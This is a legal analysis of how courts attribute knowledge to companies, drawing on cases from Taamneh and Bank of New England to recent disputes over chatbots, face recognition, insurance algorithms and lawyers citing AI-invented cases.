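Almost every company that uses a chatbot knows that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. If that were enough to count as knowledge, companies would nearly always meet the knowledge requirement. Two Supreme Court decisions about technology companies show how courts avoid that result.

The first arose from an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's family sued Twitter and other tech companies for aiding the attack by failing to keep ISIS off their platforms. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that helping ISIS in general was not enough for liability. The companies must have knowingly given substantial help to the attack itself, and the family had not alleged that anyone used the platforms to plan it. The Court reasoned that a broader rule could have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack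 in the world, SCOTUSblog reported. The Court was also reluctant to punish what it called "mere passive nonfeasance", according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the defendant had far more detailed information. Over about two years, a company working for music publishers and record labels sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to copy music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas's majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) holds that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service for that use, and that knowing about the infringement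 is not enough. To show intent, the provider must have encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the opinion apparently rejects an established test under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have decided the case on what Cox knew. Each notice identified an internet connection, not a person, so Cox might be almost certain that a connection would be used to infringe again without knowing who in the household was doing it, or whether it was a neighbor with the password.

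Both cases concern companies accused of helping somebody else do wrong. A hospital that relies on its own software to sort patients is responsible for its own conduct, so neither case would defeat an ordinary negligence claim against it. But the difference between general and particular knowledge also matters whenever liability under a statute depends on whether the defendant knew a specific fact.

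Suppose a bank's chatbot misstates the interest rate in one out of 20 answers, with no discernible pattern, and a statute forbids knowingly giving customers false information. Over 10,000 answers, the bank can be practically certain that about 500 will be false. But any given answer has only a 5% chance of being false, which is nowhere near a high probability, so the bank is in the same position as FedEx.

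Now suppose a published finding shows that the errors are concentrated in French, where the chatbot gets the rate wrong nine times out of ten. A bank that believes the finding has good reason to think that each French answer about rates is false. A precise finding can turn general knowledge into something close to particular knowledge, and the more precise it is, the harder it is for a company that has read it to rely on the FedEx argument.

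### The hospital group's refusal

The hospital group declined the vendor's offer of a local test. Whether that was willful blindness depends on who declined it, when and why. The nurse, the analyst and the person who declined the test may be three different people, so the simplest case to start with is one where a single operations director made the decision.

In one version, the director turned down the test because of its price, a month before the evaluation appeared, and never heard about the nurse's complaint. The patient might still win in negligence, but willful blindness would not help the claim because the director had no suspicion to avoid confirming.

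In another version, the director had read both the analyst's summary of the evaluation and the nurse's complaint, and then emailed a colleague that the group should refuse the test because the results would be "awkward to have on file". The evaluation and the complaint independently supported the same conclusion, and the email shows what the director expected the test to find. Refusing the test resembles Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer more than Janis's lack of curiosity. A jury could find both belief and avoidance.

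The group would then count as knowing that the assistant under-ranked Spanish messages, if the assistant did in fact under-rank them. In a passage that Browning quoted, the scholar Rollin Perkins wrote that a person who shuts their eyes has knowledge of the facts "as they are ultimately discovered to be". The group would not count as knowing that this patient's message was in the wrong place unless the assistant under-ranked most urgent messages in Spanish. The email would probably hurt the group most in a claim for punitive damages, because it suggests that the director saw the risk to patients and left them exposed to it.

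In a third version, the director had read the same two documents and declined the test because Spanish-speaking nurses were already rereading every Spanish message. This director suspected just as much and also chose not to confirm it. But the group was already acting as though the suspicion were true, so the test could have changed little about how it treated patients. If a patient still came to harm, the dispute would be about how well the nurses had reread the messages.

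## Does a company know what its staff, vendors and software know separately?

In a real hospital group, the nurse might tell only a supervisor, the analyst might tell nobody about the evaluation, and the operations director might turn down the vendor's test without hearing from either. Each would know some of the facts, and a court would have to decide whether the group knew all of them.

The ordinary rule is *imputation*, which treats one person's knowledge as another's. A company can learn things only through people, so courts generally attribute to it whatever its employees learn in the course of their jobs. The nurse noticed the misranked message while working, so the group counts as knowing about it even if the complaint went no further. *Collective knowledge* is a broader doctrine under which a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know, so it can know something that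 no individual knows.

### Two sick truck drivers

In 1972 the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C. was losing money because so many drivers at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia, were calling in sick. It began to treat sick days as unexcused absences and to send drivers a letter about each one. The company said a doctor's note would cancel the letter, but it explained the policy only by word of mouth, and two drivers testified that nobody had told them about the note.

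On September 8, the wife of a driver named Nail phoned the dispatcher to say that he had hurt his back and could not work that evening. Nail called back within the hour, learned that a letter would go in his file, and asked for his run back. Much the same happened on October 21 with a driver named Brown, who had an ear infection. Brown set off for Knoxville but became too ill to continue after 110 miles.

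Federal law made it a crime for a carrier to knowingly and willfully let a driver work when illness made it unsafe. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), Judge Dalton convicted the company over Brown and fined it $100, but acquitted it over Nail, although the dispatcher had heard about both illnesses. Between Nail's trip and Brown's, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters. The company then knew that the letters worried its drivers, so it had reason to doubt that a sick driver who asked for his run back was fit to drive. Dalton held that a company cannot plead innocence because its information was spread among several employees, none of whom could see its full significance.

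The misranked message in the nurse's complaint may be a chance error, just as one driver's change of mind may be a quick recovery. But the evaluation, like the grievance, is a reason to take the individual case more seriously.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

The best-known decision on collective knowledge concerns a rule that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 large withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in one bundle. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

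In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Under that instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". Judge Bownes, writing for the First Circuit, called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge into compartments.

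The government also had to prove that the bank acted willfully. The jury could find this if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The most direct evidence concerned Patricia Murphy, a head teller. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A jury that believed this testimony had little need to rely on collective knowledge, because one employee had both the knowledge and the intent.

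In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael of the law firm Covington & Burling read the decision this way and conclude that it probably did not depend on the doctrine it made famous. Their reading is plausible but not certain. The jury acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding the bank's failures to report, so it may have convicted the bank for its indifference. Bownes noted that employees had suspected McDonough was a bookie dodging the reports, and held that their failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could amount to flagrant indifference.

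### Scraps of innocent knowledge

Other appeals courts have been reluctant to follow the First Circuit, especially in civil cases about fraud. Westinghouse managed a nuclear site in South Carolina for the Department of Energy and wanted to hire General Physics to train workers there. Michael Kirkpatrick, a General Physics employee working inside Westinghouse, helped prepare confidential documents for the contract and then helped General Physics write its bid. General Physics certified that it had no conflict of interest, and Westinghouse passed the certificate on to the government.

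Westinghouse argued that it had not knowingly made a false statement because no single employee knew about both the conflict and the certificate. James Smith, the manager in charge, knew about the conflict, but there was no evidence that he knew about the certificate. The employee who submitted the certificate apparently did not know about the conflict.

Judge Shedd (2003), in *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company*, rejected for the Fourth Circuit the argument that one person had to know everything. Under that rule, he wrote, companies would set up separate offices that did nothing but sign certificates. But he also declined to adopt collective knowledge, which would let a plaintiff assemble "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who had never been in contact. Smith knew all the facts that made the certificate false, and that was enough. Westinghouse had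 to pay $195,000 in penalties.

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the doctrine more firmly. The company (SAIC) had promised to avoid conflicts of interest while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling slightly radioactive material, but it also worked for businesses with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all employees and agents knew into "one collective pool of information", and the jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted false claims for payment. With tripled damages and penalties, the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

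The appeals court threw out that part of the judgment. The False Claims Act does not punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence, but the instruction would have let the jury find SAIC liable for fraud even if nobody there knew of both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The government could still try to prove its case properly, because there was evidence that some employees had known about both.

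The court also explained that it did not need the doctrine to reach companies that divide up information to stay ignorant. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, a jury may find deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The plaintiff can then use the structure as evidence of the company's state of mind, without attributing to the company knowledge that no one in it had.

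Investors who sue for fraud face a similar obstacle. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit considered a surgical gown whose makers said it met the highest standard of protection. Three employees had testified in another case that the gown's test failures were well known inside the companies. Under the court's 2008 decision in *Dynex*, an investor must present facts strongly suggesting that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's own intended to deceive. The three employees had tried to raise the alarm, so they had not intended to deceive anyone. The investor also failed to show that whoever made the public statements knew what those employees knew, so there was "no connective tissue" between the warnings and the statements.

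The court left room for cases where a statement is so dramatically false that somebody in charge must have known. In an earlier case, Posner gave the example of a car maker that announced sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none. If a bank told investors its chatbot was "highly accurate" while its testers were reporting that it made errors in French, its statement would be far less dramatically false.

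### Adding up facts and adding up intent

All these courts accept that a company can know different facts through different employees. They disagree mainly about whether a guilty state of mind can also be put together from several employees. If one employee knows fact A and another knows fact B, the company knows more than either of them. But two people who each made an innocent mistake have not jointly intended anything.

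Two rulings in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, are often cited on this point. After one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people, prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge PG&E with willful safety violations based on the actions of all its employees. In 2015 the trial court refused to dismiss the charges, but it emphasized that prosecutors had asked the grand jury whether employees knew of a duty and disregarded it, not whether innocent pieces of information added up to a violation. In 2016 the court told the trial jury that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had, and the jury still convicted the company on several counts.

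Nyquist and colleagues point out that in the older cases behind the 2015 ruling, including *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, a regulation imposed a specific duty on the company, the courts read "willfully" broadly enough to include plain indifference, and the facts suggested more than an innocent mistake. Few deployers are in that position now, but a law requiring them to monitor their AI systems could put them there.

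The Justice Department has moved away from collective theories. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who led its Criminal Division, said that enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials should focus on individual misconduct. That month the department told prosecutors in new guidelines not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In December 2025 Galeotti and Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct is attributable to it, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions.

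These statements are about which cases federal prosecutors bring. They do not change the law or bind state prosecutors or an injured patient's lawyer. Nyquist and colleagues also warn companies against appearing to exploit divisions between departments, since prosecutors may regard that as intentional.

### From three facts to a fourth

Knowing several facts is different from knowing what follows from them. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, the law professor Diamantis imagines a bank where one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500. A teller at another branch knows of a second $5,500 withdrawal, but neither teller knows that the same customer made both. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000. Adding up their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but none of them is that the bank must file a report. To reach that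 conclusion, someone has to match the customer, add the amounts and apply the rule.

Courts that use collective knowledge usually attribute to the company both the facts its staff know separately and the conclusion that follows from them, often without noticing the extra step. If they attributed every conclusion that follows from what the staff know, the company would count as knowing an unlimited number of things. Diamantis proposes deciding where to stop by considering what it would have cost the company to run a system that combined the facts and drew the conclusion, and how common such systems are among similar companies.

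German civil law reaches a similar result by requiring companies to organize their information. In a 1996 decision about the sale of contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice held that organizations must arrange to record information that is recognizably important, pass it on to colleagues who need it, and look it up when there is reason to. A company that fails to do so is treated as having the information. The rule is meant to leave a person who deals with a large organization no worse off and no better off than one who deals with a single individual. An individual would have remembered the important information but not every trivial detail, so the company need not keep every trivial detail either. In 2016 the court refused to extend this reasoning to guilt, holding that a plaintiff cannot prove a deliberate, immoral deception by combining what different employees knew.

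American law has a similar rule for commercial transactions. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with variations, an organization has notice of a fact from the time due diligence would have brought it to the person handling the transaction. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for communicating significant information and reasonably following them. The rule does not cover injuries to patients, but a court could treat the lack of such routines as negligence.

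This approach suits AI deployers better than simply adding up what everyone knows. It requires steps they can plan for, such as naming one person to receive complaints about a chatbot and check them against published findings. It also avoids punishing a company just because one of its thousands of employees read a paper.

### What the vendor knows

Suppose three other hospitals had told the triage vendor that its assistant was ranking Spanish messages too low, and the vendor had told nobody. A company is normally charged with what its agents know about the work they do for it, and an agent can be an outside firm. But a vendor that sells software to many customers is usually their supplier, not their agent, so they generally aren't charged with what it knows.

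In the Westinghouse case, General Physics knew a good deal about its own conflict of interest. One of its vice presidents had refused to approve the bid because he believed the company had received inside information. But the jury could not treat General Physics's knowledge as Westinghouse's. It had to find that at least one of Westinghouse's own employees knew the relevant facts.

A vendor's knowledge can become the hospital group's in several ways. If the vendor emails a warning to the person named in the contract, the group has received it, whether or not that person forwards it. If the vendor's nurses answer patients in the group's name, they look much more like its agents, and a court could attribute to the group what they learn on the job. A contract that entitles the group to see other customers' incident reports would not give it knowledge of every report, but would make it harder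 for the group to explain why it never asked for them.

### Logs that nobody reads

The trucking cases are the best authority for treating an unread record as known. Dalton read them as holding that a carrier knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it, and in several of them those means were the carrier's own records. *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (District of Minnesota, 1971) relies on the same reasoning. It quotes a decision that held a company liable because it could have detected the violations, even though nobody admitted learning of them until months after the last one.

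Those carriers had specific safety duties, and their records were the obvious way to check compliance. A shop that keeps its chatbot's conversations for billing has no comparable duty to read them. Under the False Claims Act, unread logs would help prove reckless disregard only if ignoring them was much worse than careless. The standard is lower in a negligence claim, and a company's own logs are stronger evidence than a published finding because they concern its own system and customers.

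A failure mode may also be visible only across many log entries. Suppose the triage software logs each time a nurse moves a message up the queue. Over three months, nurses move up 2% of the English messages and 12% of the Spanish ones, but nobody compares the two rates. Each entry shows only that one nurse disagreed with one ranking. Someone has to sort the entries by language and count them to see the pattern.

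Under Diamantis's approach, the group's position would depend on how much that count would have cost and whether other hospitals do such counts. If the software already recorded each message's language, an analyst could do the count in minutes. Otherwise, someone would first have to sort thousands of messages, though a language model could now do most of that cheaply. As such work gets cheaper, it becomes harder to excuse a company for not doing it.

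### Putting a number on what a company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure this. The underlying idea, borrowed from philosophy, is that a company's databases and software are part of how it thinks, much as a notebook can serve as part of a forgetful person's memory. Perrier gives each available way of finding out a fact a score between 0 and 1:

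score = (1 + T/τ*)^-1 × (1 − error)

T is the expected time the search takes, and τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The first factor falls as the search gets slower, reaching one half when T equals τ*. The second falls as the search becomes less reliable. A company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold. Actual knowledge also requires that the company ran the search, while constructive knowledge requires only that it could have.

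Suppose τ* is 10 hours, a search finds the relevant records 95% of the time, and a separate check of the results is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps succeed 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the total error is 0.0975. The table applies the threshold of 0.7 from Perrier's simulation and compares this search with two others.

| Time | Error | Score | Does the company count as knowing? |
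|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0975 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 40 hours | 0.0975 | 0.18 | No |
| 5 hours | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Almost none | 0.29 | 0.71 | Yes |

The last two rows show a problem with multiplying speed by reliability. A company would count as knowing the result of an instant search that is wrong 29% of the time, but not the result of a flawless search that takes an afternoon. It would make more sense for a court to treat the instant result as a reason for the company to investigate, and to ask why nobody ran the slower search.

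Perrier gives no argument for 0.7. The paper allows the threshold to vary with the stakes and leaves later research to derive thresholds from regulators' guidance and enforcement. Its simulation shows how much depends on these choices. An invented company with an old-fashioned keyword search found the right documents without error in 5.9 seconds. It scored only 0.63 because the simulation's reference time was about ten seconds, so it would not count as knowing something it could establish with certainty in six seconds.

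The reference time matters just as much. Forty hours is a week's work for one person, which is not much time to find out whether software is delaying urgent care. If a court set τ* at 200 hours, the 40-hour search would score 0.75 and pass. But to choose between 10 and 200 hours, the court would have to decide how long a reasonable hospital should be willing to search, which is what the score was supposed to determine.

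The formula's inputs are more useful than its output. If a patient's lawyer could prove that querying the group's logs would have taken ten minutes and been right nine times out of ten, that would be strong evidence, with or without a threshold. The group could use the same kind of evidence to show that a search would have been slow or unreliable.

### The nurse and the analyst

Under ordinary imputation rules, the hospital group knows that the assistant ranked one Spanish message too low. It also knows about the evaluation if reading it was part of the analyst's job, but that is more doubtful if the analyst read it out of curiosity. Someone in purchasing may know that the assistant runs on the model in the evaluation.

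Even under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, these three facts would not easily amount to knowledge that the assistant under-ranks Spanish messages. The evaluation tested the model, not the assistant, and the nurse saw only one error. Together, the facts support a reasonable suspicion that a careful group would check. That could make the group liable under a "should know" standard, or under the old rule that people who learn enough to prompt questions are treated as knowing the answers. That suspicion would not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. Under the approach in *Westinghouse*, the patient would have to find one employee who had all the relevant facts, and there may be none.

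In a negligence claim, the parties would argue about why no one had put the three facts together. The patient would have an easier argument about the nurse, because any nurse would recognize that ranking an urgent message too low is important, and a hospital should have somewhere to send such a complaint. The analyst may not have known that the group's assistant used this model or that many patients write in Spanish, and so may have had no reason to tell anyone. The patient would say that the group needed only a shared mailbox and a person who knew which models its software ran on. The group would reply that it receives thousands of complaints about everything from parking to surgery, and that few hospitals had such an arrangement at the time.

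The group would be much worse off if somebody had kept the facts apart on purpose. Suppose the director had told nurses to send complaints about the assistant only to the vendor, so that nobody in the group would have a record of them. In a false-claims case, a court following *SAIC* could treat that instruction as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Under a criminal statute that requires knowledge, the prosecution would normally also have to show that the director already thought the failure highly probable. What the nurse and the analyst each knew would not prove that, but the director's reason for the instruction might.

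## How have courts and regulators judged companies whose AI failed in known ways?

The leading cases on corporate knowledge are about truck drivers, bank tellers and government contractors. Cases about companies that use AI are few and recent, and in most of them nobody has decided what the company should have known about how its system fails. Judges and regulators could usually rely on a simpler rule, such as that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers. The main exception is lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. Judges now treat these lawyers as knowing that chatbots invent cases, whether or not they knew.

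### Rite Aid's cameras

On December 19, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in stores. Cameras compared shoppers with a database of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the software found a match, it alerted employees by phone. Most entries came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

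The FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of these matches were wrong. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. Because of another, they called the police on a Black woman, although they described the photograph the software had matched her to as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Much of the complaint is about questions Rite Aid did not ask. According to the FTC, the company never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid tried the software in a few stores but did not measure its error rate. It then switched vendors, again without asking for test results. The second vendor's alerts warned that the technology could not guarantee correct matches and advised discretion. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one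 risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The FTC used the vendors' disclaimers as evidence that nobody had vouched for the product and that Rite Aid therefore had reason to ask about it.

Rite Aid also had its own records of the software's alerts. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the matched person to the database. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Most of those were obviously false, even without a technical evaluation. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert but failed to do so for about two-thirds of them, so the company could not calculate an error rate.

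Published research played a minor role in the FTC's case against Rite Aid. The FTC stated that many face recognition systems produce more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and have higher error rates for women than for men. NIST had measured racial gaps of this kind in December 2019, but the FTC named no study and gave no date by which Rite Aid should have learned of the problem. It alleged instead that the company did not try to find out whether its own software had such gaps. It called the risks "reasonably foreseeable" because Rite Aid had told employees to call the police based on a match and soon learned that some matches were false.

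Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, so no court ruled on the allegations. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores, which had ended more than three years earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023).

The law the FTC enforced does not require proof of knowledge. It prohibits practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid "was aware or should have been aware" of numerous false matches, which made the company look worse, but the agency could have won without that allegation.

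Shoppers who sue retailers for negligence have to prove what the retailer should have known. In January 2024 Harvey Murphy sued Macy's and the parent company of Sunglass Hut in Texas. He alleged that they had used face recognition to identify him as one of the men who robbed a Houston store at gunpoint in 2022, that he was in California at the time, and that other inmates attacked him in jail. The NIST study had been public for two years by 2022, but to rely on it, a plaintiff in Murphy's position would need to learn which software the retailer used and what kind of picture it had searched with, both of which are unlikely to be public.

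### Chatbots that misinformed customers

The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot concerned C$650.88. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets and applied for the discount, which the airline refused. One of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

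British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims and whose decisions do not bind courts, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

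Rivers did not ask whether the airline knew, or should have known, that its chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it, so he had no evidence of care to weigh against the false answer. Published evaluations would have helped little, because the conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release and most research on the errors of such chatbots came later. But the airline could have found this error by comparing the chatbot's answer with its policy.

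A German court examined foreseeability more closely in 2026. In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment business run by two doctors, told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and the business had never claimed on its website that they had. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent a formal warning. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat them or to pay the association's costs of €260, and the association later sued.

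Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the chatbot's false statements about the two doctors. A contractor had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, had trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such statements. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool through which Aesthetify itself spoke to customers, so the false statements were the company's own misleading advertising, whether or not it could have foreseen them.

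The judges still considered the question, in case a duty-of-care standard did apply. They reasoned that patients considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask whether the doctors were specialists, and that a conscientious company, or its contractor, should have realized that the chatbot might hallucinate, or make up, an answer. The later repair showed that this would have been easy to prevent.

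The last step is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight, since a filter for one word is easy to write once somebody has complained about that word. The step is persuasive here only because the question was predictable. If the chatbot had invented an answer about parking, the company could have argued more reasonably that nobody can write a filter for everything. The court also did not decide whether a company would be liable for false answers that a user had provoked with leading questions.

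Aesthetify argued that it could not have predicted the chatbot's mistakes, yet also that customers knew chatbots make mistakes and would check. The court rejected both arguments because, in its view, many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and the company that installs the computer has to anticipate its errors. Rivers had divided the burden between Air Canada and Moffatt in much the same way.

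The Hamm ruling cites no evaluation of any chatbot. The judges apparently considered chatbots' tendency to hallucinate too well known to need evidence. Their view of foreseeability was only an alternative ground for the decision. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

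DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. A Munich court took a similar approach to a search engine on May 28, 2026, holding the operator directly liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated overviews because these were its own content and not mere search results (LG München I, 2026).

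If this approach prevails, a bank whose chatbot misquotes a loan will gain little by proving it had never heard of chatbots failing this way. Knowledge would still affect whether the bank owes more than a refund.

### An insurer's algorithm and a hiring filter

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how much care patients will need after they leave the hospital. Families of patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the software to cut off rehabilitation care for elderly people whose doctors thought they still needed it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, they also allege that UnitedHealth knew the software had "a 90% error rate".

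The plaintiffs based that figure on appeals, not on a test of the software. They alleged that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 or more would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The insurer could argue that people appeal when their case is strong, while the families could answer that many sick, elderly patients never appeal, however strong their case.

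Even so, losing nine appeals out of ten would be a good reason to review a sample of the denials that nobody had appealed. If the families prove the figure, it may be better evidence that UnitedHealth should have investigated its denials than of how often the software is wrong. The company would also have had notice from its own files, without an outsider having to publish anything.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool is a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, Becker's reported in *Judge allows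 lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. A company can break a contract without knowing it, so the families may be able to win the contract claim without proving what UnitedHealth knew about the software. Its knowledge is more likely to matter to the good faith claim.

A published finding has already helped the families obtain documents, though not as proof of what UnitedHealth knew. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents, including some from before it began using nH Predict in July 2019. The judge reasoned that the older records could be circumstantial evidence, and cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the software and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind it. The families did not get the source code,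 according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

The Senate report could not have given UnitedHealth notice before 2024, and the company would not have needed it to know its own denial rate. The report's effect was to open the company's files, which might contain better evidence of what it knew. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class certification. UnitedHealth filed its latest amended answer to the complaint on September 4, 2026. No court has yet decided how often the tool is wrong.

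*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed him to argue that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim of age discrimination.

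The claims that Lin allowed to proceed allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley does not have to prove that Workday knew about any bias. Researchers had been publishing evidence of bias in hiring software for years, but under this theory that evidence is mainly a reason to suspect that Workday's software has the same defect. The plaintiffs still have to prove the disparity in the software that rejected them.

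The agency theory could also affect employers, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its agents know, but not what its suppliers know. If Workday is the employers' agent for screening applicants, a rejected applicant could argue that the employers should be held to know whatever Workday knows about the results. Lin did not decide that point, which was not before her.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

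Chatbots built on language models can produce fake court decisions, with names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief in New York that cited six of them. One of the lawyers said he had not known ChatGPT could make up cases. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Castel fined the lawyers because they had stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned whether the cases existed, and had vouched for them in sworn statements. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes the sanctions as based on "conscious avoidance", or willful blindness. That is a demanding standard for imposing sanctions, and lawyers who were merely ignorant might have avoided them.

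Later rulings show how the excuse lost its value.

| Date | Case | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca* | The lawyer did not know ChatGPT could invent cases. | $5,000 fine, for bad faith |
| March 2024 | *United States v. Cohen* | The client, Michael Cohen, thought Google's chatbot was a kind of search engine; his lawyer did not check the cases he supplied. | No sanction, because the judge did not find bad faith |
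| July 2025 | *Coomer v. Lindell* | The lawyers said they had filed the wrong draft. | $3,000 fine for each of two lawyers |
| September 2025 | *Noland v. Land of the Free* | The lawyer did not know ChatGPT would make things up. | $10,000 fine |
| February 2026 | *Fletcher v. Experian* | The lawyer blamed other sources for most of the errors. | $2,500 fine |

In *Noland*, a California appeals court pointed out that other courts and the press had already commented widely on invented citations. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, it no longer was. The fines did not rise steadily, because judges also consider how many errors there were and whether the lawyer was honest about them. But while a plausible misunderstanding could still help a lawyer avoid a penalty in 2024, by 2026 an appeals court would not accept that explanation.

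Professional guidance helped bring about the change. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which tells lawyers to understand the capabilities and limits of generative AI before using it for clients. Restrepo and colleagues list similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina, and say that it has "substantially eroded" the defense of being unaware. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas now requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. A lawyer who had made that disclosure would struggle to claim that the risk had never come up.

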